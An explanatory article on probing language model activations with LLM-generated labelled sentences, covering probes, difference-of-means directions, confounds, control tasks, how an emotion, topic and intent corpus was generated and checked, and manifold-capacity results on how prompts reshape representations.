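# Probing language models with LLM-generated sentences: experimental control against natural variety

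## Probes, generated sentences and the trade-off between control and variety

Probing is a way to find out what information a language model carries about a text while processing it. A researcher runs labelled sentences through the model, records the numbers the model computes, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict each sentence's label from those numbers. For example, if the probe can tell new angry sentences from new joyful ones, the numbers contain information that correlates with anger.

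Probing needs many labelled sentences, which researchers often get from another language model. They ask it for an angry sentence about politics, for example, and use the request as the label. The model that writes the sentences is called the generator, and its output is a synthetic dataset. The model whose internal numbers the researchers study is called the probed model.

### From a sentence to a vector

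A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, uses 4,096 numbers per token and passes them through 32 layers. Each layer has two parts. An attention module moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they received. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, writes the step for layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out normalisation:

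$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h'_\ell$ is the running total after the attention module has added its output. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. An activation halfway up the model is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers below have added, so every probing result is specific to a layer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes for sentiment tend to work best in the middle layers and less well towards the end.

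A twelve-token sentence has twelve activations at every layer, but a probe usually takes one vector. There are two common ways to get it. The last-token reading keeps only the last token's activation. In models that predict the next word, each activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so only the last one is computed from the whole sentence. The mean-pooled reading averages the activations of all the tokens. Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) used both in *The Geometry of Prompting*. They averaged over the sentence's own tokens, without the surrounding prompt, to study an intermediate stage of processing, and they took the last token to see how sentence-level features collect in the vector from which the model produces its answer.

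### Probes and difference-of-means directions

A linear probe scores each label by multiplying each entry of the activation by a weight for that label and adding up the results. For an activation $z$ and a weight matrix $W$, the predicted probabilities are $\mathrm{softmax}(Wz)$, where softmax turns scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Training changes only $W$ and leaves the probed model frozen. Researchers like linear probes because they are weak, whereas a more powerful classifier could itself compute the label from almost any detailed record of the sentence.

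The other standard tool needs no training at all. Take the sentences with the label ($D_+$) and those without it ($D_-$), average the activations $a(x)$ in each group, and subtract:

$$d = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} a(x)$$

With five emotions, the difference-of-means direction $d$ for anger is the mean activation over angry sentences minus the mean over sentences for the other four emotions. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) also describes a variant that subtracts the mean of the whole dataset. If a share $p$ of the sentences is angry, the variant equals $(1-p)\,d$, which has the same direction as $d$ but is shorter.

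The probe scores a new sentence by subtracting the average training activation from the sentence's activation and projecting the result onto $d$. Researchers often summarise these scores with AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance level.

A trained probe and a difference of means can perform equally well but find different directions for the same label. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compared them on sorting a model's failures on medical questions into three types. The probe reached 51.2% accuracy and the mean-difference vectors 51.5%, against about 35% for a random control, but the two methods gave geometrically different vectors. So "the anger direction" of a model means the direction that one method found on one set of texts.

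### Angry about politics, joyful about sport

Suppose a researcher collects 200 sentences, and the angry ones are mostly about politics while the joyful ones are mostly about sport.

| | Politics | Sport |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 90 | 10 |
| Joyful | 10 | 90 |

A probe that has learned nothing about emotion and predicts "angry" whenever the topic is politics gets 180 of the 200 sentences right. It also scores 90% on held-out sentences from the same source, because they have the same proportions. Topic is a confound here, a property of the text that varies with the label, so a probe can score well by detecting topic instead of emotion. The probe gets all 20 off-pattern sentences wrong, which would reveal the problem, but overall accuracy doesn't show which sentences it got wrong.

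The difference of means has the same trouble, and a little algebra shows how much. Assume for simplicity that emotion and topic each add their own vector to the activation. Subtracting the joyful mean from the angry mean then gives

$$d = (e_{\text{angry}} - e_{\text{joyful}}) + 0.8\,(t_{\text{politics}} - t_{\text{sport}})$$

where 0.8 is the 90% of angry sentences that concern politics minus the 10% of joyful ones that do. If the model separates topics more strongly than emotions, which is quite possible, most of this "anger direction" is a politics direction.

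The table has marginal balance, with 100 sentences for each emotion and 100 for each topic, but this does not stop topic from predicting emotion. Joint balance, with 50 sentences in every cell, reduces the factor of 0.8 to zero and the topic-reading probe's accuracy to 50%. A dataset that combines every value of one label with every value of the others has a factorial design. This design controls only for the properties the researcher thought to include. If the angry sentences all end in exclamation marks, crossing emotion with topic does not remove that correlation.

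Real emotion corpora somewhat resemble the table. Wegge and Klinger (2023), in *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification*, automatically sorted six human-written corpora into topics and compared the topics with the emotion labels. In ISEAR, a collection of people's reports of emotional events, death was associated with sadness, accidents with fear, and alcohol with disgust. They attribute such associations to the way people build these corpora, by searching for keywords or asking participants for an event that caused a given emotion. When they trained emotion classifiers with one topic left out, the score on ISEAR was 68 for topics seen in training and 59 for the missing one. The gap averaged 4 points over the five corpora with emotion labels, and was 1 point on a corpus of fairy tales. These were classifiers trained directly on text rather than probes of a frozen model, but a probe fitted to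 the same sentences could also use topic to predict emotion.

### Control tasks and their limits

The best-known safeguard for probes addresses a different risk, that the probe memorises. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes on the language model ELMo, using the task of labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising which word got which. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control.

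A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes had seemed interchangeable on the real task, but the control results showed that the MLP probe could memorise nearly all the control labels.

Later papers have questioned control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the random task is not much like language and that the best model for it is one that only memorises. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which uses probes to study how models count characters, argues that control tasks do not suit its setting because the probe has no fixed mapping from words to labels to memorise.

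Control tasks have a more basic limit with generated sentences. If the 200 sentences discussed earlier are given random labels as a control, the topic-reading probe scores 90% on the real labels and about 50% on the random ones. Its selectivity is an excellent 40 points because random labels break the link between topic and label along with every other pattern. A control task can therefore detect a probe that memorises but not one that relies on a confound.

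A difference of means involves no training, so it has little room to memorise, but the result still depends on the choice of texts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, showed this for directions meant to capture whether a model registers that someone is testing it. He wrote six framings that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, and wrapped each pair around identical task text. Two directions from the same pair of framings, computed on separate halves of the tasks, were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Directions from different pairs had a cosine of only 0.37. He also adapted the control task by scoring a direction built to contain no information about testing, and it still recovered a substantial part of the published scores. The standard test set makes this easy because its positive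 examples are synthetic multiple-choice questions and its negative ones are real user requests, so the form of the text alone largely separates them.

### What a successful probe establishes

A successful linear probe shows that a weighted sum of the activation's numbers predicts the label for the layer, model and sentences tested. Lee and colleagues argue that claims about linear representations are well defined only once the author states the model, the place in it, the definition of the feature and the dataset. In their example, a small model trained on the board game Othello, probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached 62 to 75% accuracy, which looked like a failure. Probes on the same model for whether the piece was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%.

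A successful probe does not establish that the model uses the information. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that "Decodability is not causality", and recommend following a probe with an intervention, which means changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. The two tests can give different results. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) decoded relations between broader and narrower concepts from all four models it studied, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions it found had only weak control over the words the model predicted.

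A probe's success also does not show that the label is a major part of how the model organises its input. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulation and a trained image model. In the simulation, a linear probe recovered two hidden variables almost perfectly from a network with random, untrained weights, once the network was about 100 units wide. In the image model, DINOv3, a probe explained 88% of the variation in the positions of objects, but those positions explained only 18% of the variation in the model's features. The same reasoning applies to language models, although the percentages may differ. Probes can accurately recover many properties from a rich enough set of features, and emotion may account for only a small part of the variation in those features.

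### Control against variety

The choice of sentences is therefore a large part of the experiment. Human-written sentences are the obvious choice, but it is hard to find enough of them with the right labels. *DailyDialog* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2017), built from websites for learners of English, is one of the few human-written corpora labelled for topic, emotion and intention. It has 13,118 dialogues and about 103,000 utterances, but 83.1% of the utterances have the emotion label "other", 0.99% are angry and 0.17% fearful. With ten topics and four intentions, the roughly 175 fearful utterances would come to about four per combination if they were spread evenly, and a third of the dialogues fall under a single topic. Cutting the corpus down until every combination had the same count would leave almost nothing to train a probe on.

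Researchers can avoid the shortage by generating the same number of sentences for every combination of the chosen labels, which makes those labels jointly balanced by design. Kirsanov and colleagues generated their sentences because they found no existing corpus with enough samples and enough labels per sentence.

Generating sentences gives researchers full control over how many sentences each combination of labels gets, but the generator determines what those sentences are like. The angry sentences about politics that a model writes on request are a different population from angry sentences about politics in general. People express anger through sarcasm or icy politeness, or by referring to something said three messages earlier, whereas a generator asked for anger is likely to make it plain. Researchers counter this with diversity constraints, which are extra instructions in the generation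 prompt to vary, say, the tense or the perspective. These widen the range of sentences in the dimensions the researcher names.

How much this matters depends on what the probe is for. Testing whether a model can represent anger separately from topic requires the crossed design, and slightly theatrical sentences may do no harm. Someone who wants to run the probe on real users' messages needs to know that it detects anger as users express it, which perfect balance does not guarantee.

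### Three things to check

Arguments about synthetic datasets often run together three questions that have separate answers.

In a synthetic dataset, the label records what the researcher asked for, but the generator may have produced something else, such as a sentence requested as angry that reads as disappointed. Human labels have errors too. The three experts who annotated DailyDialog reached 78.9% agreement. Researchers can check synthetic labels by having people label the generated sentences without seeing the request. Using a second language model is cheaper, but it may share the generator's stereotypes and therefore agree with a wrong label.

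Correct labels can still be confounded. Every label in the table of 200 sentences could be correct, and the probe would still read topic. Better annotation cannot fix this, but crossing the labels with topic can, and so can testing on a topic left out of training, as Wegge and Klinger did. Neither method detects wording that gives away the label under every topic.

The third check is whether the result holds on human text. It tests transfer, which is how well a probe or direction obtained on one kind of text works on another. A probe can pass the first two checks and fail this one if the generator expressed anger correctly and evenly across topics but in a narrow range of ways. A poor result is not enough to blame the generator, because emotion classifiers trained on one human corpus already do much worse on another, as Wegge and Klinger note from earlier work on 14 datasets. The fair comparison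 for a probe trained on generated sentences is therefore a probe trained on some other human corpus. The shortage of labels also limits this check. If no human corpus crosses emotion with topic and intent in sufficient numbers, researchers can test each label on human text separately, but not the full crossed result.

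## How a corpus labelled for emotion, topic and intent was generated

Kirsanov and colleagues studied how a prompt changes the way a model represents a sentence. For example, they asked Llama 3.1 8B to classify a sentence by emotion, and measured how well its activations separated the five emotions and how well they separated topics, which the prompt had not mentioned. This requires sentences that each carry several labels, and the labels must not predict each other. If most angry sentences were about sport, a prompt about topics could seem to improve the separation of emotions just because the two labels overlapped.

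Their February 2025 paper uses 1,000 sentences that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for the study. The probed models were Llama 3.1 8B and Google's smaller Gemma 2 2B, so neither processed sentences it had written itself.

### Why existing corpora fell short

The analysis treats all the activations for one category as a cloud of points and measures how easily a linear classifier could separate the clouds. That takes a fair number of sentences per category. Standard text-classification corpora have enough sentences, but usually only one label for each. Kirsanov and colleagues used two typical examples as a control, AG News, which sorts news items into four subject areas, and TREC, which sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. Their balanced samples had 63 and 65 texts per category.

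Corpora with several labels have other gaps. DailyDialog has all three labels but very few angry or fearful utterances. *Emotion and Intent Joint Understanding in Multimodal Conversation* (2024) describes a corpus in which three volunteers labelled each conversation for emotion, intent and speaker, but not for topic.

Collecting more text is a slow remedy because some emotions are rare almost everywhere. Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, ran an emotion classifier over 10 million web documents and found that most were neutral or happy. Combinations of labels are rarer still. Suppose one sentence in 100 is angry, one in ten is about sport, one in 50 is sarcastic, and these properties are independent. Then one sentence in 50,000 has all three, and a researcher who wants eight such sentences would have to search about 400,000.

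### Five emotions, five topics and five "intents"

The emotions are joy, sadness, anger, fear and surprise. The topics are entertainment, politics, health, sports and technology. The intents are idiomatic, metaphorical, literal, sarcastic and humorous.

The last list oddly includes "idiomatic". In research on dialogue, an intent is what a speaker is trying to do with an utterance. DailyDialog has four intents: informing, asking, directing someone, and committing to something. Those in *Emotion and Intent Joint Understanding in Multimodal Conversation* include questioning, agreeing and encouraging. "Idiomatic" describes how an utterance is worded, and a speaker may use an idiom to complain or to reassure someone.

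Psychologists who study figurative language make this distinction explicitly. *Attribution of discourse goals for using concrete- and abstract-tenor metaphors and similes* (Harris, Friel and Mickelson, 2005) describes an experiment in which Roberts and Kreuz asked people why someone would use each of eight figures of speech, including metaphor, idiom and irony. The answers yielded 19 goals, one of which was being humorous. Figures and goals did not match one to one. A third of the people asked about similes gave humour as a reason, but nobody asked about metaphors did.

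By this standard, idiomatic, metaphorical and literal are forms of expression, and humorous is a goal. Sarcastic is harder to place because irony is on the list of figures but Harris and colleagues also give sarcasm as an example of an intention behind a choice of words. "Style of expression" would be a better name for the whole set. A finding about "intent" on this corpus is therefore weak evidence of whether a model represents that someone is asking, promising or refusing.

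The categories also overlap. The paper's sample humorous sentence begins "I nearly fell out of my chair", which is an idiom, and its sample metaphorical sentence relies on "the winds of change", which is close to one. A probe that classifies the humorous sentence as idiomatic is wrong according to the label, but a human reader might well consider that classification correct.

Sarcasm also overlaps with emotion, and Reichman and colleagues treat "sarcastic" as one of their emotion labels, next to anger and sadness. The factorial design still calls for sentences that express sarcastic joy about health. Sarcasm usually means praising something the speaker dislikes, so the generator will probably write a sentence that fits one of the two labels poorly. Because the design crosses every label with every other, such combinations appear as often as natural ones, and they are the most likely to be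 mislabelled.

### One call to the generator

Kirsanov and colleagues cycled through three types of prompt. An emotion-focused prompt fixes the topic and intent and requests two sentences for each of the five emotions. A topic-focused prompt fixes the emotion and intent and requests two sentences per topic. An intent-focused prompt fixes the emotion and topic and requests two sentences per intent. Each call should therefore return ten sentences.

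The appendix prints one emotion-focused prompt in full. Its parts come in this order:

1. A request for two sentences for each emotion.
2. The fixed topic, "technology", and the fixed intent, "humorous", with a short definition of humorous intent.
3. A perspective and a tense, here the first person and the future.
4. A special requirement that at least one sentence must meet, here that it "sounds like a tweet".
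5. A ban on naming the emotion, the topic or the intent.
6. The output format, with an instruction to add nothing else.
7. A final reminder to vary the syntax.

For each call, a program randomly draws the diversity constraints, which are the perspective, the tense and the special requirement. There are three perspectives, four tenses (present, past, future and mixed) and 18 special requirements, which makes 216 possible combinations. The special requirements concern genre (such as a headline or a memorable quote), grammar (such as starting with an "-ing" word) or content (such as including a number).

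The perspective and tense constraints apply to all ten sentences, but one sentence is enough to satisfy the special requirement. If Claude wrote only one such sentence each time, about 100 of the final 1,000 sentences would meet a special requirement, or five or six for each of the 18 requirements.

All ten sentences in a call share one tense. An emotion-focused call covers all five emotions in, for example, the first person and the future tense, so a probe cannot use tense to tell the emotions in that call apart. Statisticians call this blocking. In a topic-focused call, the sentences also share one emotion, so tense and emotion can become linked. One such call might add ten angry sentences in the future tense. Random draws even this out over many calls, but more slowly than if each sentence had its own draw.

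The special requirement has a different weakness, because the generator picks which sentence meets it. If Claude tended to make the first sentence sound like a tweet, and joy was always the first heading, joyful sentences would sound more like tweets than the others. Choosing the requirement at random would not prevent this.

In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) avoided both problems by generating one text per prompt. They produced 10,000 student reviews of courses. The labels record which of 20 aspects, such as workload or clarity, each review mentions and with what sentiment. For each review, they drew the labels first, then separately drew 15 attributes of context and style from a larger pool that includes formality, hedging and length. This method needs one request per text instead of one per ten.

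Some diversity constraints also make it harder to write sentences that fit their labels. One of the 18 special requirements is to include a well-known saying or proverb, which is awkward when the fixed intent is literal. Surprise is hard to express in the future tense, because people are rarely surprised by what they can already describe. These constraints may therefore reduce label accuracy somewhat, as *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy* (2023) found for other ways of diversifying generated text.

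### The ban on naming the labels

Kirsanov and colleagues told Claude not to state the emotion "or use immediate synonyms", not to name the topic, and not to state the type of intent. Without this ban, Claude could satisfy a request for anger with "I am so angry about this printer", and a probe would only need to detect the word "angry". The five sample sentences in the appendix together cover all 15 categories and allow a small test of how well the ban worked.

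| Labels of the sample sentence | Wording that suggests the emotion | Wording that suggests the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Joy, entertainment, idiomatic | "over the moon", "the time of my life" | "concert" |
| Sadness, politics, metaphorical | "the last remnants of your faith" | "the system" |
| Fear, health, literal | "not prepared to handle" | "blood test" |
| Anger, sports, sarcastic | "constantly fumbling the ball" | "team", "ball" |
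| Surprise, technology, humorous | "nearly fell out of my chair", "suddenly" | "printer", "binary code" |

None of the five sentences contains the name of its own emotion, topic or intent, so all of them comply with the literal ban. But the joyful sentence breaks the rule about synonyms by using *over the moon*, which Dictionary.com defines as "extremely pleased; ecstatic". The labels make this likely, because a request for a joyful idiomatic sentence is very nearly a request for an idiom that means joy. "Nearly fell out of my chair" similarly expresses surprise.

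The ban has much less effect for topics. Four of the five sentences contain a noun that identifies the topic by itself, which seems hard to avoid because a sentence about sport needs some sporting vocabulary. A probe that decodes topic from these sentences could therefore be relying largely on individual words.

In the sentences with the least obvious wording, the ban prevents the label from leaking into the text but also makes the label less certain. Losing one's faith in the political system could just as well express anger as sadness, and the sarcastic sentence about the fumbling team might express disappointment. Five sentences that the researchers picked as illustrations can't show how often either problem occurs in the other 995.

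An easy way to measure the leakage is to train a classifier that is given only which words a sentence contains. Aperstein and Apartsin tested one on the course reviews. Predicting that every aspect is present gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.183. The word-based classifier scored 0.233 and BERT, a small language model that they trained on the reviews, scored 0.276, so vocabulary alone gave about half of BERT's improvement over the trivial prediction. BERT did best on aspects with a distinctive vocabulary, such as pacing and workload. Running the same baseline on the emotion corpus would show how well a probe could do without information about how the words combine.

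### From the output to a labelled sentence

The prompt requires a heading for each emotion, such as "Joy:", followed by two numbered sentences on separate lines. Kirsanov and colleagues report only that they parsed the sentences and stored them with their labels, but the layout largely determines how. A program goes through the lines, gives each sentence the emotion in the last heading it passed, and takes the other two labels from the prompt. In the printed example, both sentences under "Fear:" are labelled fear, technology and humorous. No person or model reads the sentences to decide what they express.

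This is fast and free, but it depends on the output having exactly the expected shape. If Claude writes only one sentence for sadness, a program that goes by the headings loses one sentence. A program that counts, taking the first two sentences as joy and the next two as sadness, labels the first angry sentence "sadness" and also mislabels the first sentence under each later heading. Extra text can also be mislabelled. A closing remark such as "Let me know if you need more!" comes after the last heading, so a program that doesn't filter it out would store it as an expression of surprise.

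Losing sentences can also skew a corpus if the losses are not random. In the course reviews, 841 of the 10,000 texts hit a limit on output length and broke off. Aperstein and Apartsin found that 7% of these had three labelled aspects, compared with 33% of the complete reviews, so removing them would have changed the mix of labels. Removing them made little difference to the F1 score, which was 0.275 with the truncated reviews and 0.264 without them. If a generated list always ends with the sentences expressing surprise, truncation would remove those first.

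Stricter formats prevent most of these errors. Monfared, Flek and Karimi (2026), in *Label-Consistent Data Generation for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis Using LLM Agents*, had their generator repeat each customer review's labels in machine-readable lines after the text. Software can also force a model's output to fit a fixed template, called a schema. When Aperstein and Apartsin had GPT-5.2 label 1,000 reviews under such a schema, every response could be parsed.

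### Sentences that do not fit their heading

A correctly formatted response can still have a sentence under "Fear:" that isn't fearful, and no parser can detect this. The appendix of Kirsanov and colleagues describes no independent check of the labels by people or by another model, so the paper gives no estimate of how many sentences express what Claude was asked to express.

Other generated corpora suggest that the share of misfits can be large. Monfared and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, to write restaurant reviews with a specified sentiment towards something such as the soup. They used a separate model, trained on human-labelled reviews, to check 1,800 examples. It found the intended sentiment in 72.9% of the examples from plain prompting, and in 80.4% of those from a version where Qwen also checked each sentence and rejected those that failed. The separate model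 makes mistakes too, so some of the apparent misfits probably do express the intended sentiment.

The course reviews did worse. On average, a second model found support in the text for only 58% of a review's declared labels. This may be partly because Aperstein and Apartsin had told the generator not to go through the labels like a checklist and to mention some aspects only in passing. These instructions made the reviews more realistic but, like the ban on naming the emotion, may have made the labels less clear from the text.

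Neither figure applies directly to the emotion corpus. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a stronger writer than Qwen2.5-14B, and expressing one emotion in a sentence is easier than covering up to three aspects of a course in a review. The error rate is therefore probably lower, but it is unlikely to be zero. *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning* (2026) describes generated emotion scenarios whose labels are "consistent by construction" because the same model writes both the scenario and the label. When the researchers read 50 of them, they still found cases where the emotion was ambiguous or a wrong answer option fitted equally well.

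Random label errors do less harm than systematic ones. If a random tenth of the emotion labels were wrong, a probe that always detected the true emotion would score about 90%, and the researcher would slightly underestimate the model. Aperstein and Apartsin measured this effect by testing their BERT classifier only on reviews whose text supported the declared aspects, which raised its F1 score from 0.276 to 0.307. If the sentences generated for sarcastic joy mostly express annoyance, however, the errors are concentrated in one intent, and emotion and intent do not vary independently as the labels imply.

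Many researchers use a language model to check generated text. *Persona-Based Synthetic Data Generation Using Multi-Stage Conditioning with Large Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to rate, from one to five, whether generated texts conveyed the intended emotion, and the scores were generally high. Human checking avoids the risk that the generating and checking models share stereotypes, and it would be practical for a corpus this small. At ten seconds per label, one person could judge all three labels of 1,000 sentences in a little over eight hours.

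A researcher who finds sentences that don't match their labels can correct the labels, or remove the sentences if no label fits. *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy* proposes both, along with small classifiers that extend a person's corrections to the rest of the data. Either repair unbalances the design. For example, relabelling a sentence from joy to anger leaves one cell short and another too full. It is therefore best to generate more sentences than needed, correct them, and then select the final set.

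### From the pool to 1,000 sentences

Kirsanov and colleagues removed duplicates, then drew 1,000 of the remaining sentences, 500 for training and 500 for testing. Each set has 100 sentences for each emotion, each topic and each intent. They took the worked examples in some prompts from the training set and the sentences for the model to classify from the test set.

Removing duplicates leaves near-duplicates in the corpus. Two sentences from the same call share a perspective, a tense and two labels, and may also share a joke or a turn of phrase. If one is in the training half and the other is in the test half, the test is easier than it appears. Keeping all ten sentences from a call in the same half would prevent this, but the paper does not mention such a rule.

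It mentions no limit on length either. In the samples, the humorous sentence has 23 words and the literal one 12. If jokes are generally longer, a probe could use length to tell humorous from literal sentences. *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?* (2026) uses a somewhat stricter procedure for a set of generated emotion texts. It uses seven language models instead of one, removes duplicates, and keeps only texts of 3 to 50 tokens. Lengths could still differ between categories within that range. Drawing a target length separately from the labels, as in the course reviews, addresses the problem more directly.

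Finally, Kirsanov and colleagues converted a random 10% of the sentences in each half to lower case and a random 10% to capitals. Capitals often read as shouting, so they could matter for anger, but random selection spreads them about evenly across the emotions. With 100 angry sentences in each half, about ten would be in capitals, give or take three.

### Marginal and joint balance

With 100 sentences per category, the corpus is balanced on emotion, topic and intent separately, but the paper doesn't report how many sentences have each combination of the three. Five emotions, five topics and five intents make 125 combinations, so a jointly balanced corpus of 1,000 sentences would have eight of each, four in each half.

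As with the angry and joyful sentences discussed earlier, marginal balance can leave topic as a good guide to emotion.

| | Sports | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 40 | 10 |
| Fear | 10 | 40 |

A classifier that sees only the topic gets 80 of these 100 emotions right, compared with 50 under joint balance.

With five values per label, the gap can be even wider. One half would still have 100 sentences per category if all 100 of its joyful sentences were about entertainment, all 100 sad ones about politics, and so on. A classifier that used only topic would then get every emotion right, compared with 20% under joint balance. The stated counts alone therefore do not rule out a perfect confound between topic and emotion.

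The rotating prompts make anything like this very unlikely. Each type of prompt can fix two labels in 25 ways, which gives 75 different prompts before the diversity constraints. Running each prompt once produces 750 sentences, or six for each of the 125 combinations, with two each from the emotion-focused, topic-focused and intent-focused prompts. Two rounds produce 1,500 sentences, or twelve per combination, which is enough to keep eight after removing a few duplicates.

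The paper does not report how the researchers chose the two fixed labels for each call, and an uneven choice would matter more for some prompts than for others. An emotion-focused call adds two sentences of every emotion to a single topic, so in a corpus made only from such calls, topic could not predict emotion, even if half the calls were about politics. An intent-focused call adds all ten of its sentences to one pair of emotion and topic, such as anger and sports. These calls keep emotion and topic independent only if every pair gets a similar number of calls. If a program picked the pairs at random, about nine of the 25 would get no intent-focused call in the first 25, although the pairs' shares of the calls would even out as the calls continued.

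Drawing the final 1,000 sentences adds some chance variation. Suppose the pool was jointly balanced and the researchers drew each half at random, subject only to the 100 per category. Each pair of emotion and topic would then have about 20 sentences, typically give or take four. A classifier that predicts emotion from topic alone could use these chance imbalances to get roughly 25% of the emotions right, instead of 20%, in the half it was fitted to. It would gain almost nothing on the other half, where the imbalances differ. A confound in the pool itself would appear in both halves, so testing on the other half would not reveal it. A table of counts for the 125 combinations of emotion, topic and intent would be enough to rule it out.

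## What the emotion, topic and intent corpus showed, and how far natural text confirmed it

A prompt can get a language model to name the emotion in a sentence either by describing the task in words or by showing solved examples. Kirsanov and colleagues used their generated sentences to test whether the two methods change a model's activations in the same way. They used manifold capacity to measure how separable the classes are.

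### Manifold capacity

Take the activations of the 500 test sentences at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the five emotions forms a cloud of 100 points, or manifold, in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Simply fitting a classifier to these points reveals little, because with so many dimensions a linear classifier can almost always separate 500 points perfectly, even if their labels are random. Capacity makes the task harder by taking dimensions away:

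1. Choose one emotion at random. Give its sentences the label $y_i = +1$ and all the others $-1$.
2. Use a random matrix $S$ to project every activation $x_i$ into a space with only $D$ dimensions.
3. Check whether some flat boundary through the origin has every sentence on its correct side.

Repeating these steps gives the probability of success for each $D$:

$$F(D) = \Pr\left[\exists\, w:\; y_i\, w^{\top} S x_i \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } i\right]$$

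This probability is close to 0 when $D$ is small and close to 1 when $D$ is large. The critical dimension $D^*$ is the point where it rises most steeply. For $P$ classes, the capacity is

$$\alpha = \frac{P}{D^*}$$

If the five emotions need 50 dimensions, the capacity is 5/50 = 0.1. If a prompt rearranges the clouds so that 25 dimensions are enough, the capacity doubles to 0.2. For comparison, 500 points scattered with no structure need about 250 dimensions, which gives a capacity of 0.02. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) describes a practical way to estimate a closely related version of $D^*$, which is to test 51 random labellings of the clouds in a chosen number of dimensions, then raise or lower that number until about half of the labellings are separable.

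Capacity depends on the shape of the clouds. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, give the approximation

$$\alpha \approx \frac{1 + R^{-2}}{D_M}$$

where the radius $R$ compares a cloud's spread with its centre's distance from the origin, and $D_M$ is roughly the number of directions in which the cloud varies. With $R = 1$ and $D_M = 20$, capacity is 0.1. Halving the dimension doubles it, and halving the radius instead raises it to 0.25.

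Kirsanov and colleagues replaced these two quantities with simpler ones. Their radius is the largest distance between two points in a cloud. For dimension they used the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the cloud's $i$-th principal direction. A cloud with equal variance in four directions has a participation ratio of 4. If the variances are 8, 1 and 1, the ratio is only 1.5, because one direction accounts for most of the spread. Neither measure captures how the clouds lie relative to each other, so Kirsanov and colleagues also measured correlations between the clouds' centres and directions of spread.

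### What each kind of prompt did

The probed models were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The instruction prompt announced a text classification task and listed the five categories. The demonstration prompts contained between 1 and 40 labelled sentences from the training half of the corpus, and the researchers averaged results over three random draws. The baseline prompt contained only the test sentence, followed by "Category:".

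They also trained soft prompts. A soft prompt is a short series of vectors placed before the sentence. Training adjusts these vectors directly while the model stays frozen, and they don't have to correspond to any words. The researchers tried lengths from 1 to 20 vectors and found no clear effect on accuracy.

On emotion, the instruction gave better accuracy than five or fewer demonstrations. Larger sets of demonstrations did better than the instruction but soon levelled off, and soft prompts did better than demonstrations. The accuracies were broadly comparable, but the changes inside Llama 3.1 8B differed by method:

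| Prompt | Capacity of the sentence's averaged activations | Capacity of the last token's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Little change from the baseline | Higher from about layer 8 to the final layers |
| Demonstrations | Higher in early and middle layers | Higher than with the instruction |
| Soft prompt | No peak in the middle layers, changes only in later ones | Higher in later layers, between instruction and demonstrations |

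The instruction mainly affected how the model collected information at the last token, while demonstrations also changed how it processed the sentence itself. Most of the added separability came with a lower participation ratio and a better arrangement of the clouds.

Two variations on the demonstrations help locate the cause. One replaced the emotion names with arbitrary letters, and the other consistently swapped the names, so that joyful sentences were labelled "Anger", for example. Neither change affected the sentence-level activations much, so the example sentences seem to matter more at this stage than their labels. At the last token, letters gave a much lower capacity than emotion names. Swapped names gave about the same capacity as correct ones, but the model's answers matched neither the swapped labels nor the original ones well.

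### Poor answers from separable activations

A model can misidentify emotions even when its activations separate them well. To produce a word, it compares the last token's final activation with a stored vector for every word in its vocabulary, a step called the readout. If the activations for joy and anger differ along one direction, but the vectors for the words "Joy" and "Anger" differ along another, the model confuses the two emotions although a trained probe would not.

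Kirsanov and colleagues compared good and bad sets of demonstrations. With five demonstrations, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on the examples, but capacity at the final layer barely changed. Even the worst sets gave a clearly higher capacity than the instruction, and their layer-by-layer curves were nearly identical to those of the best sets. They concluded that the readout, not the representation, causes most of the variation in accuracy.

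Their scoring rule makes readout failures more likely. They counted an answer as correct only if the label's first token scored highest in the vocabulary, so a sensible synonym counted as an error. With fewer than five demonstrations, at least one emotion name never appeared in the prompt, whereas the instruction listed all five. This could explain part of the instruction's early advantage, but not the range at five demonstrations, where the draws covered the categories as evenly as possible.

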